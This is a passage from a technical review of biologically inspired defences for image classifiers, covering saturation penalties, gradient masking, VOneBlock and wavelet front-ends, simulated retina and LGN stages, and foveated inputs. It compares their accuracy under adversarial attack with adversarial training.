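Here $h_i^l$ is the total input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is large when the unit is far from a flat region. For a sigmoid unit, whose output $\sigma(h)=1/(1+e^{-h})$ flattens near 0 and 1, they used the slope $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$ as the penalty. The slope is 0.25 at $h=0$ and 0.018 at $h=4$. For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for any negative input, the penalty was $\max(0,h)$. They increased $\lambda$ gradually during training.

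Their tests used MNIST digits and the single-step fast gradient sign method, with an L-infinity budget of a quarter of the full pixel range. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

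The penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks aimed at a particular wrong label. Some of these, such as an attempt to turn a 3 into a 7, failed even after 30 million steps. They attributed the robustness partly to flatness, meaning that an image could change a lot without changing the network's output.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own versions of the two fully connected networks and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images the whole gradient was zero, so the attack returned the image unchanged.

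The cause is rounding. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40. Its output falls short of 1 by about $4\times10^{-18}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds away, so the computed slope is $1\times(1-1)=0$. Dividing the input by ten gives an output of 0.982 and a slope of 0.018, so the attacker has a gradient to follow.

Brendel and Bethge calculated the gradient on a copy of the network with its sigmoid inputs scaled down, used that gradient to perturb the image, and gave the perturbed image to the original network. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For the ReLU network they scaled down the final layer's outputs instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

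They did not have the original code and could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. They also repeated only the single-step attack. But the iterative attacks depended on gradients too, and Nayebi and Ganguli placed no limit on how much those attacks could change the image. Without a limit, an attack can turn an image of a 3 into an image of a 7, so failure after 30 million steps suggests that the attack was broken. Athalye and colleagues later listed the failure of unlimited attacks as a warning sign of gradient masking.

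One part of the original argument does not depend on gradients. Take a linear classifier that compares an image with two unrelated templates, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the image is identical to $w_1$, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that changes the answer is

$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}$$

For templates of length 1, the denominator is smaller when a few weights dominate than when the weights are spread evenly over many pixels. The saturated networks had a few very large weights and many small ones, a pattern also found in the brain's synapses. Nayebi and Ganguli calculated that such weights could substantially raise the threshold relative to the strength of the image. This may protect a linear classifier, but it did not protect the networks that Brendel and Bethge trained.

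### Defences that rely on randomness

Athalye and colleagues found similar problems in two defences that use randomness. One, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in each layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 9% at an L-infinity budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs, accuracy at the larger budget stayed below 10%.

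The other defence randomly resizes each ImageNet photograph and adds a border before classification. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of random settings. They considered an attack over many more settings computationally impossible, but averaging gradients over random settings made one possible and reduced accuracy to zero.

These failures do not show that every noisy network's robustness comes from masking. A good test compares a network with and without noise while averaging the attacker's gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* applies this test to parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add during adversarial training. The defence showed none of the usual warning signs. The table gives accuracy under 10 steps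 of PGD at 4/255 for one version of the defence. The ResNet50 was tested on 100 ImageNet classes and the transformer on all 1,000.

| Network | Without noise | With noise, one gradient per step | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S transformer | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to raise the ResNet50's accuracy by almost 10 points, but it lowered accuracy by more than 6 points when the attack used averaged gradients. All the other versions of the noise also lowered accuracy under this attack.

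VOneResNet50 gives the opposite result. Against an attack using averaged gradients with a perturbation budget of 1/255, it kept about 30% accuracy with its noise and about 1% when trained without it. The noise therefore provides some real protection at that budget, unless a better attack overcomes the noise.

### Budgets a sixteenth and a quarter of the standard

Dapello and colleagues used two L-infinity budgets, 1/1020 and 1/255, which are a sixteenth and a quarter of the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. They compared VOneResNet50 with a ResNet50 that had been adversarially trained at 4/255. At the smaller budgets, the two models had almost equal average scores.

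In the 2025 study by Piper and colleagues, VOneResNet50 averaged 26.1% accuracy across the six original settings and six more with budgets 4 or 16 times as large as the stronger originals. It averaged 50.6% in the original six, so it must have averaged about 1.6% in the other six. These include the standard ImageNet attack at 4/255, where its accuracy could be at most about 10%, and only if it scored zero in the other five.

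Attacks with small budgets are useful for comparing ordinary networks, but they can't show that the simulated V1 matches adversarial training in general. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training remains the strongest defence against the kind of attack used in training. They argued for the simulated V1 because it needs less computation, loses less accuracy on clean images, and performs well across other kinds of damage.

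### Replacing the simulated V1 with wavelets

In work first presented at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop, Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and asked whether a front-end that used no monkey data could do better. They replaced the first layer of a three-layer convolutional network with either the VOneBlock or a scattering transform followed by noise.

A scattering transform describes an image with wavelets, which are short waves that fade out on all sides. Let $\psi_\lambda$ be a wavelet with a particular size and angle, $\phi$ a blur that averages over a neighbourhood, and $*$ the operation of sliding a filter across the image. The transform collects three kinds of output:

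$$x*\phi,\qquad |x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\phi,\qquad \big||x*\psi_{\lambda_1}|*\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|*\phi$$

The first output is a blurred copy of the image. The second measures how strongly each wavelet pattern is present around each point. Taking the absolute value discards the exact position of the wave's light and dark stripes, and blurring makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. Blurring also loses detail, such as whether a pattern is spread evenly or comes in patches. The third output recovers some of this detail by applying another set of wavelets before the blur.

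Su and Kempe's version produces 243 maps of 8 by 8 values, or 81 for each colour channel. That matches one blurred copy, 16 maps from wavelets of two sizes and eight angles, and 64 from pairs of wavelets. All the filters come from a formula. Su and Kempe tuned only the strength of the noise, which was Gaussian with the same variance everywhere.

The attacks on the networks were 20-step PGD, with 10 gradients averaged at each step, and the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The number after "plain noise" is its standard deviation.

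| Network | Clean | Single step | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, V1-like noise | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, V1-like noise | 68.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets, plain noise, 0.1 | 56.3% | 24.5% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, plain noise, 0.2 | 46.1% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
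| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD, the wavelet network with the weaker noise was more than twice as accurate as the V1 network, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower. The adversarially trained network did better than both. The V1 network's 9.5% accuracy is slightly below the 10% that a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, although an ordinary network usually scores zero at this budget.

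The 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 is less extreme than it looks next to 1/255 on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. A perturbation that uses the full budget on every pixel value has an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on ImageNet. Adversarial training on the same images at the same budget is a more useful comparison, and the V1 network is no longer nearly as robust as a network trained that way.

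### Why AutoAttack gave higher scores

AutoAttack should be the harder test, yet the V1 network scored 27.6% against it and only 9.5% against PGD. On AutoAttack alone, the wavelet networks would rank far above adversarial training, and the V1 network slightly above it.

In Su and Kempe's experiments, AutoAttack gave a higher score than PGD for all 14 networks with noise and a lower score for all four without it, including the adversarially trained one. This suggests that the noise causes the reversal, which Su and Kempe do not explain. A likely reason is that AutoAttack's versions of PGD monitor the loss and shorten their steps when it stops rising. In a noisy network the loss also rises and falls by chance, so these attacks may shorten their steps too early. Plain PGD avoids this problem because its step size is fixed.

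The network misclassified thousands of images under PGD that it classified correctly under AutoAttack, so perturbations within the budget can fool it on those images. Robust accuracy is therefore no higher than the lowest accuracy under any valid attack, apart from small variation between runs caused by the noise. That limit is 9.5% for the V1 network, 20.7% and 24.8% for the two wavelet networks in the table, and 26.2% for adversarial training, whose lowest score comes from AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. This could lower the scores further, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

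The scores for the noisy networks may also be too high because Su and Kempe used 20 PGD steps, whereas Dapello and colleagues used 64 in their main tests and up to 1,000 in their checks. More steps and more gradients per step might narrow the gap between the V1 and wavelet networks, or widen the gap between both and adversarially trained networks.

### What the wavelet comparison can decide

The wavelet network needs no measurements from animals, but its calculations resemble those in V1. The usual wavelets for images, like Gabor filters, are striped patterns that fade towards the edges. Each wavelet has two parts whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle, and the absolute value of its output is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squared outputs. Apart from a constant factor, this is the formula for the VOneBlock's complex cells. Su and Kempe's result is therefore evidence against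 the need for monkey data, but not against the usefulness of V1-like processing in general. The result resembles that of the pixel-similarity control for the mouse experiment, in which a simple formula successfully replaced recordings.

The scattering transform also has a useful mathematical property. With suitably scaled wavelets, it never increases the L2 distance between two images:

$$\|S(x)-S(x')\|_2\le\|x-x'\|_2$$

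A small perturbation therefore stays small at the output of the transform. But the later layers can still amplify it, and the wavelet network without noise scored almost zero under PGD. Adding noise raised that score but lowered clean accuracy by 20 points at the weaker setting and by 30 at the stronger one.

Su and Kempe also tested other kinds of noise. Plain noise after the V1 filters left almost no accuracy under PGD, and they concluded that the V1 filters need the biological noise. But they did not match the amounts. Their V1-like noise turns a response $z$ into

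$$z+\frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal{N}\big(0,\,|az+b|\big),\qquad a=0.35,\quad b=0.07$$

where the second term in the brackets is the variance. Even a unit with no response gets noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.07}/0.35$, or about 0.76, and responding units get more. The plain noise had standard deviations from 0.10 to 0.35, less than half of that minimum. The V1 network may simply have needed more plain noise. On ImageNet, where the group behind VOneNets also tried noise of constant variance, it worked almost as well as the biological kind.

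The random-filter control has a similar weakness. Su and Kempe fixed the first layer's weights at random values and added the V1-like noise, which gave only 0.07% accuracy under PGD. This suggests that fixed filters and noise are not enough, and that the choice of filters matters. However, the noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points with random filters, compared with 5.8 points with V1 filters, so it was probably much weaker relative to the random filters' responses. A fairer control would raise the noise until it lowered clean accuracy equally in both networks.

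The experiment may also have disadvantaged the VOneBlock. Su and Kempe used the block's default settings, which its designers chose for large photographs, and did not specify a field of view for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. If they kept the original 8 degrees, each degree would span only 4 pixels, and the images could not show stripes finer than 2 cycles per degree. Many of the block's filters respond most strongly to finer stripes. When Piper and colleagues adapted the block to Tiny ImageNet in 2024, they reduced the field of view to 2 degrees and placed the filters closer together, although they also removed the noise.

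The networks also differed behind the front-end. The VOneBlock passed 512 maps of 32 by 32 values to the next layer, over 500,000 numbers, while the scattering transform passed about 15,600, so Su and Kempe adjusted the later layers to fit. The smaller output may itself have helped, since it gives an attacker fewer values to influence. All the results come from one set of small images, CIFAR-10, and one small network, and Su and Kempe left other datasets and larger networks to future work. The ranking of wavelets above the VOneBlock may not hold for a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

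### Current scores with adversarial training

Adversarial training has improved considerably since Dapello and colleagues compared it with the simulated V1. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give scores for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks at the standard budget of 4/255:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
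|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The scores come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. AutoAttack is the harder test for every network, as expected for networks without noise.

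Swin-L is a large transformer, so its lead over VOneResNet50 is not due to its defence alone. ResNet-101 is a fairer match because it belongs to the same family as ResNet50, though it has twice as many layers. Its clean accuracy is 71.0%, close to VOneResNet50's 71.7%, but its accuracy at 4/255 is 42.2%, compared with at most about 10% for VOneResNet50. ResNet-101's clean accuracy also weakens the argument that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy too much. The adversarially trained ResNet50 that Dapello and colleagues used had a clean accuracy of 62.4%, almost 9 points below ResNet-101.

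On CIFAR-10, RobustBench had 99 entries in April 2026, all at or very close to the 8/255 budget. The leading network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network had 94.78% and 0%. Another network scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to an unusual component of that network lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. It is therefore second on the leaderboard, which ranks networks by their lowest known score. A similar check on a third network lowered accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. These results show that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even without noise.

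These leading networks are much larger than Su and Kempe's, but the leaderboard also includes a small five-layer convolutional network, trained specifically for robustness, with 44.73% clean accuracy. It provably classifies 32.24% of test images correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The wavelet network with the stronger noise has similar clean accuracy, 46.1%, but its accuracy falls to 24.8% under PGD, and because PGD is a single attack, that figure is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

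Much of the recent progress in adversarial training has come from more data and larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) cites 50 million additional training images on CIFAR-10 and larger networks, such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, on ImageNet. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A V1 front-end requires neither extra data nor a larger network, so it could still be worthwhile where adversarial training takes too much compute and the expected perturbations are very small.

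Dapello and colleagues suggested combining their front-end with adversarial training for greater robustness, but earlier combinations like this have not always worked. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% with a better attack, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, which did not prepare it for a stronger one. A VOneNet trained on adversarial examples would face the same risk if the training attack did not average its gradients over the noise.

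## Other properties of early vision built into networks

The VOneBlock takes raw pixel values as input, but in the real visual system the retina and then the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, transform the signal before it reaches V1. These stages compensate for overall brightness, compare each point with its surroundings and adjust to local contrast. The eyes also move constantly and see fine detail only near the point of gaze. Several groups have built these properties into networks, either in front of a simulated V1 or instead of one.

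### Simulating the retina and LGN

Piper and colleagues designed a retina and LGN front-end in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It has two parallel pathways, named after the types of cell they imitate. The P pathway has three channels, which compare red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow. The M pathway has one colourless channel. As in the VOneBlock, the front-end's weights are fixed, and training changes only the layers after it.

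The first stage is light adaptation. In the 2025 version, it subtracts the image's mean value $\bar x$ from every pixel and divides by the same mean:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

A pixel of 0.6 in an image with a mean of 0.4 becomes 0.5. If the light dims by half, the pixel falls to 0.3 and the mean to 0.2, and the result is still 0.5. The 2024 version used the mean of a broad neighbourhood instead. When Piper and colleagues later fitted the size of that neighbourhood to LGN data, it grew until it covered almost the whole image, so they switched to a single mean for the whole image.

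Next comes a filter called a difference of Gaussians, which compares a small central spot with a wider surround. At distance $r$ from its centre, its weight is

$$w(r)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{r_c^2}\right)-k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{r_s^2}\right)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and surround, and $k$ is the relative strength of the surround. The filter responds to spots and edges, and much less to even areas.

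The third stage, contrast normalisation, divides each filter output $z$ by the typical strength of the outputs around it:

$$z_{\text{CN}}=\frac{z}{\big(c_{50}+\sqrt{z^2 * w}\,\big)^{n}}$$

Here $z^2*w$ is a weighted local average of the squared outputs. The 2024 version used $n=1$ and $c_{50}=0.3$. If an output and its local average strength are both 0.3, the result is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. Doubling the contrast raises the result only to $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. The 2024 version applied this stage to the M pathway alone, and the 2025 version applied it to both pathways.

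The 2025 version also adds noise. LGN cells vary less from trial to trial than V1 cells do, so Piper and colleagues added a smaller amount of noise at the LGN stage and more after the V1 filters, keeping the final variance equal to the mean response. They chose the front-end's other parameters by showing its simulated cells moving stripes, as physiologists do with real cells, and minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left[\log_2\frac{R_i}{\bar r_i}\right]^2$$

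where $R_i$ is a property of the simulated cell, such as the radius of its surround, and $\bar r_i$ is the average that experimenters measured in monkeys. A property at half or double its measured value adds 1 to the total. The fit was uneven. The centre radius of the P cells came out at 0.041 degrees, compared with a measured 0.042, but the radius of the area that excites them was 0.094 degrees instead of 0.236.

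### Corruptions, attacks and changes of style

In the 2024 study, Piper and colleagues removed the VOneBlock's noise and tested only common corruptions. They trained four copies of each network on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy and average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

| Front-end | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, corrupted | VGG16, clean | VGG16, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
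| None | 58.0% | 22.0% | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| V1 | 57.4% | 24.3% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Retina and LGN | 57.6% | 24.7% | 43.7% | 19.1% |
| Retina, LGN and V1 | 55.7% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% |

Adding a simulated retina and LGN helped one network as much as adding a simulated V1, and helped the other network more. Adding all three helped most, and even raised the ResNet18's accuracy in fog from 20.7% to 25.3%. On ImageNet, fog was one of the worst conditions for the noisy VOneBlock, and removing the block's noise recovered most of the lost accuracy. Together, these results suggest that the VOneBlock does poorly in fog because of its noise rather than its filters.

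In 2025, Piper and colleagues moved to full-size ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, restored the noise and added adversarial attacks. They also tested domain shifts, where the objects stay the same but the style changes, on five sets of pictures that include cartoons, pencil drawings and paintings.

| Test | Ordinary ResNet50 | With V1 | With retina, LGN and V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
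| PGD, L-infinity 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Average of 12 attacks | 8.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Corruptions: noise | 29.2% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Corruptions: blur | 34.6% | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Corruptions: weather | 36.1% | 32.6% | 30.6% |
| Corruptions: digital | 49.5% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| All corruptions | 38.8% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Domain shifts | 33.4% | 37.1% | 38.1% |

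The extra stages improved accuracy under attack most at intermediate perturbation budgets. At the smallest budgets, the networks with and without them scored about the same, and at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 both misclassified almost every image. An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3% accuracy over the same 12 attacks, all of which used PGD and averaged 10 gradients at each step. Averaging 64 gradients lowered accuracy only slightly, but Piper and colleagues report no AutoAttack or black-box results.

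Accuracy on corruptions again rose on average but not for every type. Compared with the ordinary network, it rose by more than 10 points on noisy images and fell by 5.5 points under weather effects. Most of the gain on domain shifts came from V1. The gain was largest on pencil drawings, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.5% with V1 and to 33.9% with all the stages, and there was none on black-and-white sketches. The adversarially trained network did slightly better than either front-end on domain shifts, at 39.5%, but worse than both on corruptions and clean images.

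Much of the benefit of adding a simulated retina and LGN disappeared under training with PRIME, the augmentation method that Piper and colleagues also combined with the VOneBlock. With PRIME, adding them raised average accuracy under attack by 2 points, lowered clean accuracy by 2 points, and hardly changed accuracy on corruptions and domain shifts.

The full front-end also protected two other networks, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Over the six weaker attack settings, it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, from 20.9% to 45.6%, and that of CORnet-Z from 17.6% to 31.1%. Their clean accuracy fell by 6.7 and 8.5 points, respectively. Piper and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-B0 adapts poorly to altered input because its designers optimised it closely for ordinary ImageNet images.

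### Which stages do the work

Piper and colleagues tested which stages matter by removing them one at a time and retraining the network. The attack scores below are averages over the six weaker settings.

| Network | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions | Domain shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 72.9% | 50.5% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Retina, LGN and V1 | 70.5% | 53.8% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| Without the P pathway | 60.7% | 46.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% |
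| Without the M pathway | 70.3% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
| Without light adaptation | 69.8% | 55.1% | 40.4% | 37.4% |
| Without contrast normalisation | 70.7% | 53.5% | 41.7% | 38.0% |
| Without LGN noise | 72.6% | 48.5% | 41.9% | 37.4% |
| Without V1 | 71.6% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 38.2% |

Removing the P pathway worsened every result, as expected, because it left the network with a single colourless channel. The M pathway and contrast normalisation made no difference. Light adaptation helped a little with corruptions but, if anything, made attacks easier, possibly because it divides the whole image, including the attacker's perturbation, by the mean brightness. In a dark photograph, this makes the perturbation larger relative to the noise that comes later.

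Noise again accounts for the gain under attack. When Piper and colleagues removed the LGN noise and increased the V1 noise to keep the final variance equal to the mean response, accuracy under attack fell below that of the network with V1 alone. The retina and LGN therefore added protection only when part of the noise entered before the V1 filters. Overlapping filters receive the same random values from this earlier noise, so their responses vary together. Later layers cannot average away shared noise as easily as independent noise, which may be why it hides an attack better. Preble and colleagues found a similar advantage for correlated noise, but in a second layer rather than a first.

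The last row complicates the case for the VOneBlock. A network with a retina and LGN but no V1 did slightly better than one with V1 alone on attacks, corruptions and domain shifts, though it lost about one point of clean accuracy. It used four channels, compared with 512 in the VOneBlock.

### How closely a front-end has to match V1

Barbulescu and colleagues claim that a V1-like front-end must match the measured statistics of V1 to improve robustness. Their experiments and the original ablation by Dapello and colleagues support this only for common corruptions, since uniform sampling did not lower VOneResNet50's accuracy under attack.

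Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to the mixture of filters in each version. They grouped filters by cell type, preferred frequency and size, and found that the strengths of the groups' connections to the next layer had a correlation of 0.75 between the two versions. They also estimated each group's influence on the rest of the network by multiplying its connection strength by its average response and its number of filters. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.18.

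That explains why one set of V1-like filters did better than another, but it does not show that V1-like filters are necessary. In the 2024 study by Piper and colleagues, a front-end with no V1 stage improved accuracy on corruptions at least as much as V1 filters with the monkey distribution. They based its settings on measurements of the retina and LGN, but did not compare it with a version whose settings were deliberately wrong. That comparison would show whether biological accuracy matters at that stage.

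A closer match to V1 did not reliably make the 2025 networks more robust. Piper and colleagues scored the front-ends on how closely the distributions of 22 properties of their simulated cells, such as preferred angle and receptive-field size, matched those in monkey V1, with 1 being a perfect match. The full front-end scored 0.826. Removing the M pathway or contrast normalisation lowered the score to about 0.77 without affecting robustness, while removing the P pathway raised it to 0.845 but made the network much less robust.

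The same happened with shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture belongs to something else. People mostly follow shape. The ordinary ResNet50 did so 18.8% of the time, the network with V1 31.6% and the full network 48.9%. Removing the P pathway raised the figure to 77.8%, by far the closest to human behaviour. The network without that pathway was also the least accurate of the biological networks.

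### Divisive normalisation and mixtures of front-ends

Contrast normalisation is one case of divisive normalisation, which neuroscientists use to describe many parts of the brain. In its general form, a cell's response is

$$R_i=\frac{x_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^{n}+\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j^{\,n}}$$

where $x_i$ is the cell's own input, the sum covers the inputs to a pool of other cells with weights $w_{ij}$, and $\sigma$ keeps the response finite when the pool is silent. The cell thus signals how strong its input is compared with its neighbours' inputs. If fog halves every input, the response falls by much less than half, as long as the pool's activity is large compared with $\sigma$.

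According to Piper and colleagues, Cirincione and colleagues (2022) added a normalisation layer to a simulated V1, which made it more robust to common corruptions and more similar to real V1. The reported gain does not cover adversarial attacks. It also contrasts with the 2025 ablation, in which normalisation in the retina and LGN made no difference. This may be because of where the normalisation was applied. Among V1 filters, cells tuned to different angles and sizes can suppress one another, whereas each channel in the LGN model is normalised only by its own activity nearby. Ordinary networks also contain normalisation layers, which may already provide some of the same benefit.

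Baidya and colleagues also tested their average of eight networks with different V1 front-ends only on corruptions, and this method requires training and running all eight. Piper and colleagues tried an average that takes less computation, running one noisy network several times on the same image. Averaging the class scores improved accuracy only slightly on clean, corrupted and restyled images. Averaging just after the V1 stage mostly lowered accuracy, probably because it removed the noise that the later layers had been trained on. Most of the benefit of the eight-network average must therefore come from having separately trained networks with different front-ends.

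### Looking from a fixation point

The retina samples a scene unevenly because its colour-sensitive cells, the cones, are densest in the fovea, the small area at the centre of gaze, and become sparser towards the edges. Receptive fields in V1 grow with distance from the centre of gaze, and V1 has fields of several sizes at each distance. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, based two defences on these facts that require no adversarial training.

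The retinal fixations mechanism picks a point in the image and resamples the pixels around it, so that the region near the point takes up more of the new image and the periphery takes up less. The cortical fixations mechanism cuts out four squares centred on the point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 pixels. The smallest square shows fine detail and the largest shows the wider scene. Each square goes through its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches' outputs.

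Both networks process an image from five fixed points and average the results. Because averaging could help by itself, Reddy and colleagues included a baseline that averages five ordinary crops. On clean ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 59.5% for an ordinary ResNet18, 61.3% for the five-crop baseline, 62.9% for retinal fixations and 56.3% for cortical fixations.

Most of the attack tests used small sets of ImageNet classes and five steps of PGD. With L-infinity budgets up to 0.02, about 5/255, the two methods raised accuracy by between 0 and about 30 points over the better baseline. They had no advantage at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was more robust than either method, and the accuracy of both methods had fallen to about zero by a budget of 0.05, or 13/255. The gains were about the same with 20 PGD steps. Single-step and black-box attacks were weaker than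 PGD, and the fixation points did not vary at random, so there was no obvious gradient masking.

The benefit of retinal sampling seems to depend on its unevenness. Shrinking and re-enlarging the whole image uniformly made networks less robust than the baseline. For cortical fixations, a plain blur improved robustness slightly, the widest square alone improved it more, and the four squares together improved it most. Reddy and colleagues suspect that both methods make a network rely on larger features.

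Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, blurred the periphery instead of resampling it. Their method, R-Blur, first adds Gaussian noise to the image, then makes one copy in colour and one in grey. It blurs each copy with a Gaussian whose width at a given pixel is

$$\sigma=0.05\,W\,\big(1-D(e)\big)$$

where $W$ is the width of the visual field in pixels, $e$ is the pixel's distance from the fixation point and $D(e)$ is an estimate of how sharply people see at that distance. In the far periphery of a 224-pixel image, the width approaches 11 pixels. R-Blur then mixes the copies, so that the centre is sharp and colourful and the edges are blurred and mostly grey. At test time, the network averages its predictions over five fixation points, which a version of DeepGaze III, a model of where people look, chooses for each image.

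Shah and Raj also tested Reddy and colleagues' retinal sampling and the VOneBlock, using a modified ResNet18 for all methods. They attacked the networks with 25 steps of AutoPGD, using L-infinity budgets from 0.002 to 0.008 (about 0.5/255 to 2/255) and several L2 budgets. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 0.1% | 33.6% |
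| Average of five shifted and rotated copies | 68.3% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7% | 2.2% | 32.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 35.8% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 61.3% | 43.5% | 34.2% |

Retinal sampling did no better under attack than averaging five altered copies of the image, a method unrelated to the retina. Reddy and colleagues had reported much better results, but they tested mainly with 10 and 100 classes, which give an attacker fewer wrong answers to aim for, and mostly used 5 steps of PGD instead of 25 steps of AutoPGD.

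R-Blur was the most robust of the three biological methods, but it lacked their usual advantage over adversarial training, which is higher clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of the adversarially trained network, and its accuracy under attack was less than half as high. It did better only on corrupted images, by almost 5 points. Shah and Raj attribute much of the loss on clean images to poor fixation points. Using the correct label to choose the best point for each image would bring clean accuracy within 2% of the ordinary network's.

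The two biological methods that did best under attack are the two that use noise. In an ablation on ten classes, Shah and Raj found that adding noise during training contributed most to R-Blur's robustness, followed by the blur that varies with distance. A uniform blur helped much less, which they take as support for imitating the fovea. But their uniform blur was 10.5 pixels wide, close to the strongest blur R-Blur applies, so it erased detail that R-Blur keeps near the fixation point. A uniform blur of average strength would be a fairer comparison.

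The blur seems to add some robustness beyond what the noise provides. Shah and Raj also certified R-Blur with the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 noisy copies of each of 200 images. R-Blur trained without noise kept more than half the certified accuracy of R-Blur trained with noise. Compared with an ordinary network trained on noisy images, R-Blur did slightly worse when the test noise matched the training noise. It did better when the test noise was twice as strong as the training noise, by more than 10 points at an L2 radius of about 1 on ImageNet.

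### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the boldest claim for a defence of this type in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Even when people fix their gaze on something, their eyes make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades. The smallest shift the image by about 2 arcminutes, and the fovea can resolve about 1, so every microsaccade changes what the fovea's cells receive. The usual explanation is that these movements stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that microsaccades also make vision more robust, because the brain identifies an object from a stream of slightly different views.

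Their network receives such a stream all at once. For CIFAR, it makes four copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and enlarges the smaller three to 32. It adds noise, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, slightly alters the contrast and colour, and stacks the copies into one input with 12 channels.

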